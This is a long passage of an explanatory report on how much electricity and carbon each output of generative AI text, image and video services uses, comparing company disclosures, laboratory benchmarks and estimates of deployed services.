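The company also reported emissions of 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for its model Mistral Large 2. It labels this the footprint of training but adds that the figure applies "after 18 months of usage", so it is unclear how much comes from training and how much from answering users. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, called the report the best data available but criticised it for not separating the two.

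### Microsoft's modelled estimate

Microsoft calculated its figure instead of metering a service. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) combined the speed at which servers with H100 chips produce text with the servers' power and the data centre's overhead. For models with more than 200 billion weights, they estimated a median of 0.31 Wh per query, with the middle half of the estimates between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. The peer-reviewed journal *Joule* published the study in 2026, but the estimates still rely on assumptions about traffic rather than measurements of Copilot, Microsoft's own assistant.

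Of these studies, Microsoft's best shows how much a median can understate total energy use. On its website, Microsoft says that a billion ordinary queries would take about 0.7 gigawatt-hours, which is a mean of 0.7 watt-hours per query, more than twice the median.

The gap grows when some answers are long. If 10% of the billion queries produce long answers, such as code or multi-step reasoning, the total rises to 1.7 gigawatt-hours. The 900 million ordinary queries would use 0.63 gigawatt-hours, leaving about 10.7 Wh for each long one. The long queries would then use 63% of the electricity, close to the 60% that Garland and Heneghan found in their model of Australian universities.

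### Companies without a per-output figure

Anthropic has published no energy figure for an answer from its Claude models. When it released Claude 4, it said that outside experts help it analyse its company-wide carbon footprint every year, but gave no results. Willison responded by calling on the company to publish the numbers.

As of August 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had disclosed its total emissions or published a sustainability report, according to *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026). Anthropic told Raimonde and Maxwell it was working with Watershed, a carbon-accounting company, to measure its footprint. OpenAI said it was coordinating with its data-centre partners before a Californian reporting deadline. Both answers concern company-wide emissions rather than energy per output.

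Meta publishes training emissions for its Llama 3 and Llama 4 models, but Carbon Trust notes that these figures cover only the electricity used by the GPUs. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published details such as the type of chip and the length of training, which others can use to estimate the energy used in training. Neither disclosure covers the energy used per answer.

In September 2026, Fowler, Almatov and Fein (2026) wrote in *Vals Environmental Impacts Report* that AI labs still offered little transparency. That month, Sustainable AI Group released a method for outsiders to estimate the energy use of closed models.

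### Why the figures cannot be compared

| Source | One output | Published result | Statistic | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues (Google) | Gemini text prompt, length not given | 0.24 Wh | Average of the model serving the middle prompt | None |
| Altman (OpenAI) | ChatGPT query, not defined | 0.34 Wh | "Average" | None mentioned |
| Mistral AI | 400-token answer | 1.14 g CO₂e, 45 mL water | Impact of one additional answer | Two consultancies |
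| Oviedo and colleagues (Microsoft) | Text query, about 300 tokens of output | 0.31 Wh | Median of modelled estimates | Journal peer review |
| Verten (Synthesia) | Minute of presenter video | About 0.18 g CO₂e, by division | Mean | None mentioned |

The published figures do not show whether a Gemini prompt uses less energy than a ChatGPT query. Google's median for Gemini is 30% lower than Altman's 0.34 Wh for ChatGPT, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. Altman's might cover only active accelerators, in which case Google's ratio of total to accelerator energy, about 1.7, would raise it to 0.58 Wh. If it already covers everything and is a true mean, it should be compared with Google's mean, which is unknown. If that mean exceeded the median by as much as Microsoft's does, it would be about 0.54 Wh, and Gemini would use more. The two services may also handle prompts of very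 different lengths.

The carbon figures differ even more, partly because the companies use different accounting methods. Mistral's 1.14 grams is 38 times Google's 0.03 grams per prompt. Mistral uses the carbon intensity of the local grid, while Google uses market-based accounting, which gives a company credit for the clean electricity it buys. Elsworth and colleagues give Google's grid average for 2024 as 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, or 94 after counting its clean electricity purchases. Using the higher number raises Google's result to about 0.09 grams per prompt and cuts the ratio to 12. The remaining gap may come partly from different answer lengths, hardware or measurement boundaries and partly from a real difference in efficiency, but the published data are not enough to separate these causes.

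Mistral's water figure, 45 millilitres, is about 170 times Google's 0.26 millilitres. Google counts the water that evaporates when its data centres are cooled, whereas Mistral's life-cycle figures also include impacts from manufacturing servers.

Careless repetition has distorted the OpenAI figure too: ITPro gave it as 0.034 Wh, a tenth of what Altman wrote.

### What critics say is missing

Google has received most of the detailed criticism, largely because it published enough detail for others to examine. One complaint is that outsiders don't know what a typical prompt is. Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, valued the data from a real service but found no precise definition of "prompt". The Decoder objected that Google gave no average prompt length and left out heavier tasks, such as analysing documents and generating images. Without the length, a developer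 cannot run a comparable test on another model.

In *Big tech's selective disclosure masks AI's real climate impact*, Joshi argues that Google could easily have published the mean and the range as well as the median. He also criticises the company for reporting only on text while promoting video generation, which uses far more energy.

Google chose the median because a few extreme prompts distort the mean. This justifies publishing the median but not withholding the mean. The team already had each model's average and number of prompts, so calculating the overall mean would have taken almost no extra work.

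Google's omission of the number of prompts is harder to defend on technical grounds, because it had to count them to calculate the 0.24 Wh. With the count and the mean, readers could see whether growing use had cancelled out the savings per prompt. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google's electricity use, water use and emissions all reached records in 2025, even as its data centres became more efficient. This suggests that efficiency has not kept up with growth, although the totals cover the whole company, not only Gemini.

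## How do laboratory benchmarks measure energy per output?

Because companies publish so little energy data, most per-output figures come from laboratory benchmarks, in which researchers run a model on hardware they control and record the power it draws. The three main benchmarks for generative AI are the AI Energy Score, the ML.ENERGY Benchmark and MLPerf Power. They differ in their settings, batching and which equipment they measure, and these differences can change a result several-fold.

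### One measurement, step by step

Delavande and colleagues, for example, report that generating a clip with the video model CogVideoX-5B used 25.3 Wh.

The tester first chooses the model and its settings. One team kept each model's default settings. Defaults make a test easy to repeat, but they differ between models, so a model can look efficient simply because its default clip is small.

The next choice is the hardware, in this case a single H100. The result applies to that chip, and the small spread between runs does not measure how much one H100 differs from another.

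The first runs of a program are often slower because the software is still loading and optimising itself, so the team discarded two warm-up runs for each prompt and measured the next five. With 50 prompts, that makes 350 clips per model. At 31 minutes per clip, the test would take more than a week on one chip for WAN2.1-14B.

The choice of prompts hardly matters for images and video, as explained earlier, but it matters a great deal for text. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mistral Large gave answers that were on average 36% longer than those of Mixtral 8×7B, another Mistral language model. Longer answers take proportionally more computation, so a benchmark that reported only energy per word would miss this difference.

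While the model runs, a program reads the GPU's built-in power sensor through NVML, Nvidia's management library. Delavande and colleagues used CodeCarbon for this, and the ML.ENERGY team uses its own tool, Zeus. The readings are least reliable for short runs. A sensor that updated ten times a second would give only about seven readings during the 0.68 seconds AnimateDiff needs for a clip. A chip still hot from the previous run also draws somewhat more power for the same work. ML.ENERGY warned in its March 2026 newsletter that accurate measurement is hard when runs are short or follow one another closely.

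Some researchers don't measure power with a sensor and instead multiply the running time by the chip's maximum rated power. Chung and colleagues found that this overestimated energy use by a factor of up to 4.1, with the largest error for a small model that writes code. The error is usually much smaller for image and video models, which run the chip close to its maximum power.

To the GPU's 21.6 Wh, the team added 2.4 Wh for the processor and 1.3 Wh for memory. The processor reading is less stable than the GPU reading. For WAN2.1-14B, it varied by about 11%, compared with 0.1% for the GPU. The memory figure is a rule-of-thumb estimate, but doubling it would raise the total by only about 5%. The total excludes fans, network equipment and power supply losses.

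Finally, the tester divides the energy by the number of outputs. This is simple when the model makes one clip at a time, but live services usually process several requests together. For images and video, the ML.ENERGY team divides the batch's total energy by the number of requests. For text, where requests start and finish at different times, the team waits until the server is full, calculates the average energy per token and multiplies that by the average number of tokens in an answer.

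Testing with a batch of one can greatly overstate the energy used for text. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches could cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. The effect is small for video.

Batch size can also change which model uses less energy. In the 2025 tests, Microsoft's Phi-3 Small used less energy than Phi-3 Mini once the batches were large enough, although Small has nearly twice as many weights. Its design needs less memory per request, so the chip can handle more requests at once. A benchmark that runs one request at a time would not show this advantage.

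### AI Energy Score

Hugging Face launched the AI Energy Score in February 2025 with partners from Salesforce and Cohere. According to Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* (2025), the first leaderboard ranked 166 models on ten tasks. The tasks include writing text, generating images and recognising speech, but not generating video.

The AI Energy Score benchmark uses 1,000 queries for each task, drawn from three existing datasets. The image prompts come from COCO captions, which describe photographs; DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts that people wrote for Stable Diffusion; and a dataset called Nouns. Each model runs all 1,000 queries ten times on H100 chips, processing one query at a time. CodeCarbon records the energy used by the GPU, processor and memory, but only the GPU's energy counts towards the score.

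Generating 10,000 outputs is manageable for image models but not for slow video models. WAN2.1-14B would need 217 days on one H100 to generate that many videos, so a video task would require far fewer prompts.

The image results on the December 2025 leaderboard range from 0.19 to 1.64 Wh per image. All twelve results date from February 2025, and the list omits newer models such as Flux and Qwen-Image. The project also runs image models with 32-bit numbers, although 16-bit numbers are common. The AI Energy Score documentation acknowledges that the number format can substantially affect energy efficiency, so the image scores may be well above what the same models use in practice.

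The team turns these results into stars by dividing the range between the lowest and highest energy use into five equal bands. For images, each band is about 0.29 Wh wide, and any model below about 0.48 Wh gets five stars. Seven of the twelve models do, although the least efficient of the seven uses twice as much energy as the most efficient. Adding a model can also change other models' ratings. If a model that used 3.58 Wh were added, ten of the current twelve would have five stars, and Stable Diffusion XL would rise from one star to three with no change in its energy use.

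The results also suggest a problem with the test settings. Stability AI trained SD-Turbo to make an image in as little as one step, so it should use far less energy than ordinary models of similar size. On the AI Energy Score leaderboard, it uses 0.190 Wh, almost the same as the ordinary models Counterfeit (0.187 Wh) and Openjourney (0.197 Wh). The most likely explanation is that the test ran all three with the same number of steps. The result for the larger SDXL Turbo supports this. It uses 0.39 Wh against 1.64 Wh for standard Stable Diffusion XL, but its images usually have a quarter as many pixels, which is enough to explain nearly all of the difference. If the test did give fast and ordinary models the same number of steps, the leaderboard greatly overstates the energy that the fast models use in practice.

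### The route for closed models

Developers of closed models can take part without handing over their models. They download a container (a package with all the test software), run it on their own H100 GPU and upload the logs. They must also formally confirm that the results are accurate.

Hugging Face's *AI Models Hiding Their Energy Footprint?* (April 2025) reported that no closed-model developer had submitted a model it was using in production. Fifteen of the 20 most-used models on OpenRouter that month were closed. All twelve image models on the December leaderboard are open.

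The design of the test may be another reason, besides reluctance to disclose. The container works only with models compatible with two of Hugging Face's software libraries, Transformers and Diffusers, and it checks that the chip is an H100. Google would have to adapt a model that it normally runs on TPUs. A developer would also have to publish a result for a batch of one, which for text could be several times higher than the energy its service uses.

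### Thirty times more energy for reasoning

The December 2025 leaderboard added reasoning models, which the project found used on average 30 times as much energy as models without reasoning. Bloomberg's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025) gave the ratio as 100 on December 4, but a version of the same story published a day later (Metz and Bass, 2025) gave it as 30. Ebert and colleagues, who include the project's two leaders, also give 30.

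Individual models differ widely from the average. According to Ebert and colleagues, some models used 150 to 700 times as much energy as their base model, partly because they produced 300 to 800 times as many tokens. The leaderboard lists five small models twice, apparently with reasoning off and on. The energy ratio between the two entries ranges from 46 for Qwen3-0.6B to 697 for SmolLM3-3B. Since all five ratios are above 30, the average must either include other models with much lower ratios or come from dividing one group's average energy use by the other's.

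Chung and colleagues, of the ML.ENERGY team, reached a similar ratio by a different method. They found that answering graduate-level science questions with reasoning took on average 25 times as much energy as ordinary conversation without it. Qwen 3 32B used 23 times as much energy per answer, because its answers were 11 times as long and each token took 2.1 times as much energy. Energy per token rose because long answers fill the chip's memory and leave room for fewer requests at once. Part of the increase comes from the harder task, since the two sets of questions were different.

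The absolute figures are much further apart. With reasoning, Qwen 3 32B used 0.61 Wh per answer in the ML.ENERGY test, while SmolLM3-3B, which has about a tenth as many weights, used 12.8 Wh in the AI Energy Score test. Different questions, answer lengths and chips explain some of the gap, but batching is probably a major cause, since the ML.ENERGY server handled 128 requests at once.

### ML.ENERGY and MLPerf Power

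Researchers at the University of Michigan created the ML.ENERGY Benchmark to measure models' energy use under conditions close to those of a live service. ML.ENERGY's *Release* (2026) announced version 3.0 of the benchmark and its leaderboard in February 2026. Version 3.0 covers 46 models on seven tasks, with 1,858 combinations of model, chip and settings. Seven of the models generate images and five generate video. University of Michigan's *AI energy use* (2026) presents the software and the leaderboard as a way for developers to reduce costs and strain on the power grid.

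The video models used about 7 to 322 Wh per clip. The published comparison of image and video models uses the settings that gave each model its lowest energy use on a B200 chip, so a company that wants faster results may use more. In the 2025 tests, for example, the most efficient settings for making an image with Stable Diffusion 2.1 in under five seconds took 3.63 seconds and used 21% less energy than the fastest settings.

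The server set-up can matter even more for text. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B could process at most 64 requests at once on one H100. On two H100s it could process 2,048, and its lowest energy use per token fell by 68%. Compressing models' weights from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers increased energy use by a median of 30% in batches of 8 to 16 requests, but reduced it by 11% in batches of 65 to 256.

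MLPerf Power is an optional part of MLPerf, the industry's standard test of how fast computers run AI. Participants connect a power analyser to the machine, so the result includes the fans and power-supply losses that a GPU sensor misses. It is the most complete measurement of the three, but only people with physical access to the hardware can carry it out. It is more useful for choosing a server than an image generator because, as Chung and colleagues point out, it tests at most a few models per task, and sometimes only one.

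| | AI Energy Score | ML.ENERGY Benchmark | MLPerf Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | Hugging Face and partners | University of Michigan | MLCommons, an industry consortium |
| Hardware | H100 | H100 and B200 | Participant's own system |
| Batching | One request at a time | Many batch sizes | Participant's choice, within the test's rules |
| Image and video models | 12 image, no video | 7 image, 5 video | At most a few models per task |
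| Boundary | GPU | GPU | Whole computer |

ML.ENERGY is the best of the three starting points for estimating the energy use of a real image or video service, because its software and batching are the most realistic. To complete a GPU-only figure, the AI Energy Score's documentation recommends adding the energy used by the CPU, memory, network and storage, then multiplying the total by the data centre's PUE.

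### Why one CogVideoX clip took 25 watt-hours and another 944

In May 2025, *MIT Technology Review* published a figure of 944 Wh (3.4 million joules) for a five-second CogVideoX clip. That is 37 times the 25.3 Wh that Delavande and colleagues measured for CogVideoX-5B. Luccioni, who ran the experiments for the article, also co-authored the Delavande study.

Part of the gap comes from which hardware each figure covers. Bahi's database describes the 944 Wh as GPU energy that the journalists doubled to allow for the rest of the server. The article's image figures support this. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* gives the GPU energy for a Stable Diffusion 3 image as 1,141 joules, while Willison quotes 2,282 joules for the same image, twice as much. If the journalists treated video the same way, the GPU used about 472 Wh, which is still 22 times the study's GPU figure of 21.6 Wh.

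Most of the remaining gap probably comes from a difference in model version. CogVideoX-5B makes 49 frames at eight frames a second, so its default clip lasts about six seconds, not five. The article's clip better fits the later CogVideoX 1.5, which makes 16 frames a second and so needs about 81 frames for five seconds. Its default frame is also larger, at 1360 by 768 pixels instead of 720 by 480.

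The newer clip has about five times as many pixels in total. If energy grew in proportion to the number of pixels, the GPU would use 108 Wh. If it grew with the square of that number, the GPU would use about 540 Wh. The estimated 472 Wh is near the top of this range, while 944 Wh for the GPU alone would be well above it. The number of steps is unlikely to be the main cause, because the newer clip would have needed about 1,100 steps instead of the usual 50 to explain a 22-fold difference.

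Chung and colleagues measured CogVideoX 1.5 at the larger frame size. It used more energy than WAN2.1-14B, which used roughly 80 Wh, but no more than HunyuanVideo, which had the highest result in their test at 322 Wh. Even 472 Wh is therefore about 1.5 to 6 times their result for CogVideoX 1.5. Their more efficient software probably explains some of the difference, and a different number format or clip length could explain more.

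The article's comparison with images also depends on the settings. It reported that the video used 700 times as much energy as a high-quality image, which implies about 4,900 joules per image. The ratio would be about 1,500 if the video were compared with the 2,282-joule image from the same article.

Both CogVideoX figures are plausible for what was measured, but the clips and measurement boundaries differed. The ML.ENERGY range of roughly 80 to 322 Wh of GPU energy is better evidence than either for CogVideoX 1.5 on well-optimised software.

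## Why does a deployed service differ from the benchmark?

A live service may use much less energy per output than a laboratory run of the same model, or several times more. Operators save energy by handling requests together and by running faster versions of a model, but they use extra energy to keep spare machines ready and to run additional models that most benchmarks leave out. For text, the savings usually outweigh the extra use. For images and video, the balance is unknown because no published study appears to have measured a live service's electricity use.

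### Batching, energy and waiting time

These invented numbers illustrate batching. Suppose a chip draws 700 W and takes 10 seconds to produce one output. If one request leaves some of the chip's capacity unused, a batch of eight might take 20 seconds. If one request already uses the full capacity, a batch of eight takes 80 seconds.

| | Each user waits | Energy for the batch | Energy per output |
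|---|---|---|---|
| One request | 10 s | 1.9 Wh | 1.9 Wh |
| Eight requests, chip with spare capacity | 20 s | 3.9 Wh | 0.5 Wh |
| Eight requests, chip already full | 80 s | 15.6 Wh | 1.9 Wh |

With spare capacity, each output takes a quarter of the energy, even though every user waits twice as long. An outsider who timed the service and multiplied 20 seconds by 700 W would get 3.9 Wh per output, eight times the real figure. Queues make this calculation even less reliable because a waiting request uses almost no energy.

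Text generation usually leaves some of a chip's computing capacity unused. A language model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. Most of the chip's computing units sit idle during that reading if it is serving a single user, but it can use the same reading to generate tokens for several users at once.

Delavande and colleagues calculated that an H100 running the main parts of WAN2.1 has to process about 300 to 590 tokens at once before computing speed, rather than memory, becomes the bottleneck. A chatbot contributes only one token per user at a time, so it needs hundreds of simultaneous users to reach that level. This roughly matches measurements by Chung and colleagues, in which the language model Qwen 3 Coder came close to its best efficiency on a B200 at about 512 simultaneous requests.

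A default WAN2.1 clip has 76,500 tokens, so one clip fills the chip by itself. Eight such clips on one H100 would take about 55 minutes and still use about 79 Wh each. That fits the earlier measurements, in which batching up to four clips barely changed the energy per clip. Coignion and colleagues found no published evidence that any large video service batches clips. Even a 1024 by 1024 image, with 4,096 tokens, is well above the threshold.

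Changing the number format or adding chips can also shorten waiting time while increasing energy use. Chung and colleagues found that, in batches of 17 to 64 requests, language models using 8-bit numbers were typically 12% faster than the 16-bit versions but used about 1% more energy. When they added B200 chips without changing the batch size, energy per token always rose, although users got their answers sooner in 81% of cases.

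### How services save energy

Batching matters little for video, but operators can save energy in other ways, several of which are missing from the public WAN2.1 code that Delavande and colleagues tested. They cite two from the developers' paper. Diffusion caching reuses intermediate results that hardly change from one denoising step to the next, and saves a factor of up to 1.62. Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits and gives a speed-up of about 1.27. If the two gains multiplied fully and the chip's power stayed the same, the default clip would use about 38 Wh of GPU energy instead of 79. The gain from quantisation is less certain because it is a gain in speed, and 8-bit numbers increased energy use for most of the image models in the tests described earlier.

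Distillation can save far more by training a model to reach a similar result in fewer steps, often without the second run that guidance requires. By the WAN2.1 formula, going from 50 steps with guidance to four without it would cut the transformer's energy use by a factor of 25, from 79 Wh to about 3 Wh. Picture quality may drop, which the formula does not measure.

At least one commercial service already works this way. *Avatar V* (HeyGen Research, 2026) describes HeyGen's system for making videos of computer-generated presenters. Distillation made generation more than ten times as fast, and the system also reuses intermediate results and combines small computing operations into larger ones. It runs on more than 5,000 GPUs and has served millions of requests.

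Newer chips save more energy on text than on video. In Chung and colleagues' tests, the B200 used a median of 35% less energy than the H100 for text at the same speed requirements, compared with 15% less for images and 4% less for video. Individual text results ranged from 82% less energy to 53% more. The B200 did worst when users needed very fast answers, because several H100s working together could then be more efficient.

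A service's average also depends on what its users ask for. Coignion and colleagues recorded 3.3 million public videos from OpenAI's Sora over 54 days in early 2026. Of these, 80% were at 480p, well below the 720p of the default WAN2.1 clip, and 76% lasted five seconds. They estimate that an eight-second 720p clip uses 102 Wh of GPU energy, while clips with Sora's mix of lengths and resolutions average 24.4 Wh. The fourfold difference comes almost entirely from users' choices, since both estimates assume the same video model and software. Private videos and videos on services that professionals use may be longer or higher in resolution.

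### What a service adds

The 24.4 Wh covers only GPUs that are generating a clip. Counting everything else, Coignion and colleagues arrive at about 100 Wh. They don't publish the breakdown per clip, but their shares and settings give approximately the following:

| Part | Energy per average clip in 2026 (Wh) |
|---|---|
| GPUs generating the clip | 24 |
| Idle GPUs | 1 |
| Rest of the servers, network equipment, cooling and power conversion | 42 |
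| Training | 34 |
| Storage | Under 0.2 |

The total is about 67 Wh, or 2.8 times the GPU energy, excluding training, which a per-output figure normally leaves out. Most of the increase comes from equipment around the GPUs. The calculation multiplies GPU energy by 1.53 for the rest of the server, by 1.14 for other computing equipment and by a European average PUE of 1.49. Google's data centres are more efficient, and with their PUE of 1.09 the ratio falls to about 2.0, not far from the 1.7 that Google's own figures for Gemini imply.

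Idle chips add little to a service's energy use. A service needs enough chips for its busiest hours, so some sit idle the rest of the time. The team estimated how much capacity sits idle by comparing average and peak generation rates. The average was 62% of the peak for Sora and 46% for HeyGen. An idle H100 draws only about 59 W, against 700 W at full power, so these rates would add 5% to 10% to the energy used by the busy chips. However, neither company has said how many chips it keeps running, and the processors and fans around an idle GPU may draw a larger share of their full power than the GPU does. Google estimated that idle machines account for 10% of Gemini's total energy use.

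Many services also rewrite a user's prompt before they generate anything. In *From Evaluation to Enhancement* (2026), which tests a rewriting method for video models, rewriting took 3 to 5 seconds, while generating the video usually took more than 60. Rewriting may account for a smaller share of the energy than of the time, since language models generally draw less power than video models.

Prompt rewriting could account for a larger share of the energy when the image model is efficient. Chung and colleagues measured 0.151 joules per token for the language model Qwen 3 32B in large batches. At that rate, generating a rewritten prompt of 200 tokens would use about 0.008 Wh, nearly a tenth of the 0.086 Wh per image used by the most efficient model that Bertazzini and colleagues tested. A service with small batches would use more energy per token.

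Safety filters are harder to assess because published measurements of their energy use are lacking. A filter that processes a finished clip once should use little energy compared with a model that has processed the whole clip 100 times. But the energy used to make a clip is wasted if the filter rejects it, or if the job crashes and has to start again. If one clip in five never reached a user, the energy per delivered clip would rise by 25%.

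Generating sound adds to a service's energy use, but Delavande and colleagues describe the amount used for audio in services such as Veo as unexplored. HeyGen's system uses a separate model to produce speech, and an image model to create the scene before the video model starts.

Generating a small video and upscaling it takes more energy than generating the small video alone, but it can take much less than generating a large one directly. HeyGen generates a low-resolution video and then passes it to a second model that sharpens it in very few steps. By the WAN2.1 formula, a clip takes 18 Wh at 832 by 480 pixels and 364 Wh at 1920 by 1080. If a similar model sharpened the small clip in four steps at the higher resolution, that would take another 29 Wh, for a total of 47 Wh. A benchmark that tested only the first model would miss more than half of this total, and one that assumed direct generation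 at full resolution would give a figure nearly eight times too high.

### Several clips for one prompt

Some services generate several versions per prompt and let the user choose. xAI reported that its generator Grok Imagine had produced 1.245 billion clips in 30 days. According to Coignion and colleagues, it makes about four clips per prompt. Each prompt then uses about four times the energy of a single clip, even if the user keeps only one.

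This can also distort industry totals. To compare services, the team counted each set of four Grok clips as one video, which gives 3.8 billion videos a year for Grok and 6.2 billion for all the services they could observe. But their figure of 24.4 Wh is the energy for generating one clip once, so the calculation appears to leave out three-quarters of Grok's clips. Counting every clip would raise the observed total to about 17.6 billion a year. The electricity for generating them would rise in proportion if Grok's clips use about as much energy as the average clip.

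### How large the gap is for text

The best-known attempt to measure the gap comes from Oviedo and colleagues, the Microsoft researchers who estimated 0.31 Wh for a typical text query. They conclude that figures from tests and estimates that ignore batching and other production methods are 4 to 20 times too high. Their own figures come from a simulation that uses this formula:

energy (Wh) = PUE × server power (W) × output tokens ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600)

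An eight-GPU H100 server can draw up to 10.2 kW, and the team assumed that a busy one averages about 70% of that. They took the number of tokens per second from published tests of fully loaded servers, then drew 10,000 random combinations of answer length, power and PUE for each model. Batching affects the estimate through the number of tokens per second. With a PUE of 1.2 and 300-token answers, the server would have to produce about 2,300 tokens a second to use 0.31 Wh per answer. At half that speed and the same power, each answer would use twice as much energy.

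Three comparisons in the paper show where the range of 4 to 20 comes from. The researchers adjusted the figures in the second column to 8-bit numbers, which they also assumed in their own estimates.

| Model | Without batching (Wh) | Production estimate (Wh) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.25, estimated by the International Energy Agency | 0.63 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.01, measured by AI Energy Score | 0.09 | 11 |
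| Mixtral 8×22B | 1.25, estimated by the International Energy Agency | 0.06 | 21 |

Only the Llama row is based on a measurement, and none of the production figures was measured directly. All the researchers work for Microsoft, which benefits if AI's energy use looks small. Their simulation assumes busy servers, so a service with few users would use more energy per answer.

Independent measurements nevertheless support the main conclusion. For Llama 3.1 70B with 16-bit numbers, AI Energy Score measured an average of 1.72 Wh per query when running one request at a time. The same model used 0.08 Wh for a 300-token answer in a test by Caravaca that Oviedo and colleagues cite, and the ML.ENERGY leaderboard gives a median of 0.04 Wh. AI Energy Score's figure is therefore about 40 times the leaderboard's for the same model. Differences in questions and answer lengths, and between an average and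 a median, probably explain part of this gap but seem unlikely to explain most of it.

That is much more than the three- to fivefold effect of batch size that Chung and colleagues reported. One possible reason is that their range may not start from a single request. In their comparison of 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, for instance, the smallest batches contained eight requests. Faster serving software also explains some of the difference.

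Even the ML.ENERGY figures don't fully describe a live service, because Chung and colleagues measure text generation only while the server is full, and a real service is partly idle every night. Oviedo and colleagues add 31% for uneven demand, spare servers and networking when calculating the total for a billion queries. So the AI Energy Score is probably far too high for a busy chatbot, and ML.ENERGY is probably somewhat too low, mostly because it counts only the GPUs.

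### What is known about images and video

The 4-to-20-fold correction should not be used for images or video. Oviedo and colleagues explicitly exclude them, and most of the correction comes from batching, which saves little energy when generating either.

The closest to a study of a whole image-generation service is a life-cycle assessment by Berthelot and colleagues. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* summarises it as covering users' devices, networks, web hosting and data management, and gives its result as about 7.8 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per request. The GPU energy given earlier for a Stable Diffusion 3 image, 1,141 joules, corresponds to 0.13 grams on the average American grid. The 60-fold difference shows how much the choice of what is counted can matter for carbon. We can't use it to work out the service's electricity use, because the two figures cover different models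 and a life-cycle assessment can also include the manufacture of equipment.

For video, the closest evidence is the estimates by Jegham, Gamazaychikov and Luccioni mentioned earlier, which are based on each model's design and what outsiders can observe. According to Coignion and colleagues, the four commercial models need 72% to 92% less energy than the unadjusted WAN2.1 formula predicts for an eight-second 720p clip, while the three open models need 5% to 31% more.

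The comparison is between different models, so it can't show how much of the commercial services' apparent 4- to 12-fold efficiency advantage over laboratory runs comes from better design and how much from better operation. The open models' figures also look inconsistent. The estimate for WAN2.1-14B is 383 Wh for what should be a 192-frame clip, but Delavande and colleagues measured 360 Wh for an 81-frame clip at the same resolution. Either the estimate assumes much more efficient software or it refers to a shorter clip.

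Coignion and colleagues also checked their figure of 102.1 Wh against prices. An H100 uses that much energy in about 525 seconds, and renting one for that long would cost between $0.30 and $1.20. One seller charges between $0.07 and $1.50 for clips of five to eight seconds. These prices are consistent with the figure, but they would also be consistent with one half as large.

An outsider can therefore estimate a service's energy use per clip only within a wide range. The default WAN2.1-1.3B clip takes 79 Wh on the laboratory's GPU. A service that ran a four-step version in efficient data centres might use about 5 Wh, including cooling and the rest of the server. One that ran the public code in average European data centres would use about 220 Wh. Neither estimate includes rejected clips or extra versions.

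### How figures go out of date

A benchmark tests one version of a model, but a company can change its service at any time without telling users. For text, these changes have mostly reduced energy use. Google, for example, claims a 33-fold fall for the median Gemini prompt. Oviedo and colleagues expect better models, software and hardware together to cut the energy of a text query by another factor of 8 to 20. They considered only methods that companies already use or are likely to adopt within a generation of models or chips, but the combined saving is still a projection.

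Video may be moving in the opposite direction. Among the estimates by Jegham and colleagues that Coignion and colleagues reproduce, every later version uses more energy than the earlier one:

| Earlier version | Later version | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Veo 3: 30.8 Wh | Veo 3.1: 39.5 Wh | 28% |
| Seedance 1: 80.0 Wh | Seedance 1.5: 102.1 Wh | 28% |
| HunyuanVideo: 411.4 Wh | HunyuanVideo-1.5: 478.5 Wh | 16% |

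These estimates cover only three model families, but they make it risky to treat an old figure for video as an upper limit.

New model versions appear often. Coignion and colleagues counted 27 laboratories that trained and released a commercial video model between 2024 and late 2026, and they assume that each trains one or two models a year. Services can also disappear. OpenAI closed Sora in April 2026, shortly after Coignion's team finished collecting Sora videos, so their data on clip length and resolution come from a service that no longer exists.

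The hardware also changes, though this may save less energy than some forecasts assume. Coignion and colleagues project that if people keep making the same number and kind of videos, GPU energy per clip will fall from 24.4 Wh in 2026 to 10.2 Wh in 2030. Part of that fall comes from replacing H100s with B200s, which they expect to need about 37% less energy per clip, based on the chips' rated speed and power. In the tests by Chung and colleagues, the median saving for video was only 4%, which would make the 2030 figure about 15 Wh.

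Some services use several models, so the service's name doesn't identify which one handled a request. HeyGen's editor sends some prompts to the company's own models and others to Sora, Veo or Kling, according to Coignion and colleagues. Carbon Trust gives the example of Leonardo, which sells access to models from other developers, including Veo. Two identical requests to such a service could run on different models in different companies' data centres. An energy figure for the service would change with the mix of models, even if the models themselves stayed the same.

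### When the ranking survives

A benchmark can misstate energy use and still rank models correctly if its errors affect all of them about equally. This is most likely for open image and video models that one operator runs with the same settings. Iyengar and colleagues confirmed that computing speed is the main limit for image diffusion, and that the number of operations predicts energy use. A model that needs five times the operations of another should also need roughly five times the energy in a deployed service. Cooling and idle machines raise both models' energy use by a similar factor.

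Differences in data centre efficiency can reverse the ranking of two models only if their benchmark results are close. A data centre with a PUE of 1.49 uses 37% more electricity than one with a PUE of 1.09 for the same computing. A model that needs twice as much energy as another would therefore still use more electricity even in the more efficient data centre.

Distillation can reverse a benchmark's energy ranking of two models. WAN2.1-14B used 4.6 times as much energy as WAN2.1-1.3B for an identical clip. If a company distilled only the larger model to four steps without guidance, it would need about 14 Wh, while the smaller one would still need 79 Wh. The original ranking, though correct for the versions the laboratory tested, would then be wrong for anyone choosing between the two services.

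For text, production methods alone can change how models rank on energy use. In the comparison by Oviedo and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B uses less energy than Mixtral 8×22B without batching (1.01 against 1.25 Wh) but more in production (0.09 against 0.06 Wh). This evidence is only suggestive, because the first two figures come from different organisations and the last two from a simulation, but the Phi-3 measurements described earlier show the same kind of reversal on a real chip. DeepSeek-R1 uses the most energy of the three in both cases, so large differences are more likely to persist in production.

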